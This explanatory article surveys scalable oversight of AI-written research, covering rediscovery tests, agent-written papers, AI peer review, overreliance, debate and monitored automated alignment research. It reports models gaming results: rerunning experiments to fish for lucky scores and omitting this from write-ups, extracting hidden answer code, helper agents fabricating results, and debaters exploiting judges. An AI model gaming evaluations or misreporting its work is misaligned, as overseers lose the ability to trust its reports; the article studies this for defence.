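Scalable oversight methods let people judge AI work that is too hard or too abundant for them to check unaided. Most break a difficult judgement into easier ones or have models criticise each other's work. They assume that work is easier to check than to produce. This was clearly true of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which anyone can check with routine algebra.

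Errors in experiments can be hard to detect. Someone who doubts a training result may have to repeat the training, which would cost about as much as the original run. Even a perfect repeat wouldn't show that the researchers had compared their method with a weak alternative or left out failed runs. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

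### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could match a recent human invention they had never seen. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) is a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train models, and no internet access. Each had to invent a new way to improve a partly trained model, test it and write it up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the models' methods with SDPO by how much each improved on a strong existing baseline.

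On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that part seems to have come from older methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. According to Owen and Bye, both models recognised the problem in their transcripts but carried on. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the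 trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

The new mechanisms did little, but the write-ups described them in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work they relied on. Owen and Bye don't know whether the models were deliberately cheating or confused. Either way, a person has to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent do the research.

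METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so the finding is unlikely to reflect a wish to embarrass the company.

Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't mention. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so they too had difficulty carrying out an idea. The test covered only one technique, and Epoch AI plans to repeat it with others.

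### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team led from Princeton University, gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

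An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, GPUs and full internet access. The original authors, who knew an AI had written the paper, then graded it as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for one software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

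The main problem was how the agents tested their hypotheses. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and when an early test failed, they dropped the idea instead of designing a better test. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt will fail.

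The agents sent their drafts to other AI reviewers, including a copy of the same model that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

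Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents made up or misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught each one. When the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also produced a weak paper and honestly reported a negative finding. The same model inflated its results in Epoch AI's study, possibly because that task rewarded a higher score, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper.

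Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers published the experts' reviews so that others can judge, but for one of the two projects they withheld the agent's paper and the detailed logs because the original paper was still unpublished. The models are no longer the newest, but in November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

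The experts easily saw that the papers were bad, but they had spent months on the same questions, while ordinary reviewers have a few hours. According to Kirgis and colleagues, when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected in a second review.

### What a finished paper leaves out

Some flaws are almost impossible to detect from a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source AI systems that carry out whole research projects. They looked for four faults: unsuitable benchmarks, test data that leaks into training, misused metrics, and reporting only the results that came out well. They found several of these faults and asked journals and conferences to require logs and code with each paper.

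There is good evidence that logs of how an AI system did its research help in detecting flaws in its papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of papers from two AI research systems in which about half the cases were flawed. Judgements based on the paper alone were right 53.7 per cent of the time, close to chance. With the logs, accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent.

Reviewers can miss invented experiments in minor parts of a paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers that reported side experiments nobody had run, although the writing agent's instructions explicitly forbade this. The main results were real, so a reviewer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

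AI reviewers are also weak at noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Sol's unreported reruns were an omission of this kind.

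### How small error rates add up

Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia hopes to build communities of AI scientists that build on their own earlier discoveries, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). Errors can build up in the same way, as when a sign error in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts invalidated two others.

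A simple calculation shows how much depends on the checking. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 5 per cent, or 50, are flawed. Checking finds and removes 60 per cent of the flawed ones, or 30, and wrongly rejects none of the sound ones. That leaves 970 results, of which 20 are flawed, or about 2.1 per cent. In general, if a share p of the results is flawed and checking removes a share d of the flaws, the flawed share left is

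r = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

A reader would be right to trust any one of these results. But suppose a conclusion depends on 20 of them, and a flaw in any one would overturn it. If the flaws are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 results is flawed is 1 − (1 − r)²⁰, or about one in three.

| Share of flaws removed | Flawed share left | Chance that all 20 results are sound |
|---|---|---|
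| None | 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 44% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 66% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% |

The calculation leaves out the chance that someone discovers a flaw later, as might happen when an experiment that builds on the flawed result fails. It also treats every flaw as fatal, although many would only weaken a conclusion.

When one model both writes and checks the results, d is likely to be lower for the model's own mistakes than for mistakes in general, because it may miss an error for the same reason it made it. If d fell from 60 to 20 per cent, the chance that all 20 results are sound would drop to 44 per cent. If d stayed at 60 per cent and a second, independent checker caught 60 per cent of the remaining flaws, the chance would rise from 66 to about 85 per cent. Litvak's results suggest that combining different systems helps, since together they caught 22 more errors than the best one alone.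 But he didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when systems are combined.

Agreement between results is also weaker evidence when they could share a mistake. In an extreme case, all 20 results depend on one assumption and are wrong if it is false. The chance that all are sound is then about 98 per cent, higher than if their flaws were independent. But there is a 2 per cent chance that all 20 are wrong and support each other, which would practically never happen with independent flaws. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each find a new model safe. If they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, a reader who treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

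### When people rely on AI too much

A person can be the independent checker only if they don't simply adopt the model's view. Overreliance means accepting AI output with less checking than its error rate warrants, and several recent experiments have measured it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where human judgement should matter most. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right. When the model's answer was wrong, the change in their accuracy could easily have been due to chance, and they adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern.

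How much people rely on a model depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct. On sentences where the model was unsure, it was right 60 per cent of the time, while people working alone were right 69.3 per cent of the time. People relied on the model too much when they saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence. When they saw only the evidence it had collected, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong.

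Overreliance can also distort the tests that AI researchers use. Researchers often treat labels from people as the correct answers when they score a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some with suggestions from a model. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. The model scored up to 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, against their labels than against labels from people working alone. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be smaller where answers are clearly right or wrong.

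Reviewers also use AI. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that, in one analysis, at least 15.8 per cent of reviews at the machine-learning conference ICLR were AI-assisted. These reviews gave slightly higher scores than human reviews of the same papers, but that doesn't show which reviews were right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can easily supply.

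AI help can be worth having even when people rely on it too much. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check court claims that the defendant hasn't answered. The reviewers accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from the mistakes they accepted. They had a list of definite requirements to check, which someone assessing a new research idea usually doesn't have.

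### AI critiques for human reviewers

Human review sets a low standard for catching errors. When researchers inserted a flaw into a paper at a major machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified it, whereas GPT-4 could, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). In a randomised trial at ICLR, a model gave reviewers comments on their reviews, and 27 per cent of them made changes. Their reviews became about 80 words longer, and people who compared the versions judged the revised ones more informative, though not necessarily better at catching errors.

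The AI conference AAAI produced full AI reviews of its submissions in less than a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, who preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The system also caught more planted errors than the underlying model did alone. The error test is more useful than the survey, because people's opinion of a review may depend partly on how thorough it looks.

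AI reviewers did badly in other tests. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that they missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they hadn't seen. In the most hostile test cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers. Those papers were written to fool them, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary submissions. But a model trained on AI reviewers' approval could learn the same tricks without anyone intending it.

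*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests twelve systems on 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers, and also counts false alarms on copies without the planted errors. A specialised tool called SKEPTHICAL was the best at finding citation errors in astrophysics papers, but on machine learning papers it had no clear lead over the best single model, so a tool that performs well in one field may not do so in another.

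### Debate between two models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more structured form of criticism, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The researchers hoped that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone would recognise it once the opposing model pointed it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. The debates covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

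After the debates, the judges chose the right answer 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent before. Random guessing would be right half the time. In a comparison test, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, and the judges could question it. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. When several people judged each debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

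Debate helped weaker models less as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of model judges did no better than smaller ones. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In more varied panels, the opposite happened. This is another reason not to rely on many copies of the same checker.

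Debate also did better in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where it raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Among people who started with mainstream views, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. But in the study of factual sentences, debate brought no significant gain even where the model was right.

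Carro and colleagues also review attempts to train models through debate, which had similarly mixed results. In one, training on a weaker judge's verdicts improved the models' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, debate made the models less likely to chase a high score without doing the intended task.

Irving also co-wrote the warning about automated alignment research. He and his co-authors see two gaps in debate and other existing methods. Breaking up a hard question still leaves smaller judgements that experts may disagree on, such as how relevant an experiment is. And nobody has a good method for combining the answers when they share hidden assumptions. The debate experiments above used claims with known answers, so they didn't test either problem.

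### Turning judgements into measurements

The best evidence for optimism comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), who made the task easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they chose ten faults that public tests can already measure, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them for up to 48 hours.

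For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The team asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine them.

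They also designed the set-up to catch self-deception and cheating. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and nobody could change the description afterwards. A monitor compared the description with the code. The team found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, much as Sol and Fable 5 did. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have failed to recognise some tricks. The hidden test is better protection because its score doesn't depend on the monitor.

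Replication could make such checks possible for more AI research. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026) are training models to repeat published experiments and scoring the attempts with automatically generated marking schemes. If repeating an experiment took little time and money, a reviewer could ask for a replication instead of relying on the write-up. Replication would expose scores that were due to luck and side experiments that were made up, but not a test that measures the wrong thing.

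Bowkis and colleagues would answer that measurable faults are the easy part of the problem. Chen and colleagues largely agree, and cite this warning as a reason for choosing problems with ready-made tests. The two groups disagree about how much of alignment research can be turned into such problems. At some point, agents will probably design the tests too. A flaw in a test would then affect every method that other agents developed to score well on it, and all the scores would still go up.

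Rewarding a model for research that convinces people could make its remaining errors harder to detect, because training would reduce the errors people notice but not the ones they overlook. Better AI reviewers would help, but training agents against them could create the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them with AI help. They also suggest testing oversight methods on finished research projects that a model hasn't seen and whose correct conclusions are known.

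Such tests need people who can recognise a wrong conclusion. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) warns that early-career researchers may be especially likely to trust AI too much, because they may still be gaining the knowledge to spot a bad answer. Producing a successful paper with AI doesn't show that they have gained it. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people still choose the tests, but they would need some research experience to choose good ones. The experts who rejected the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues had that experience because they had spent months working on the same questions.
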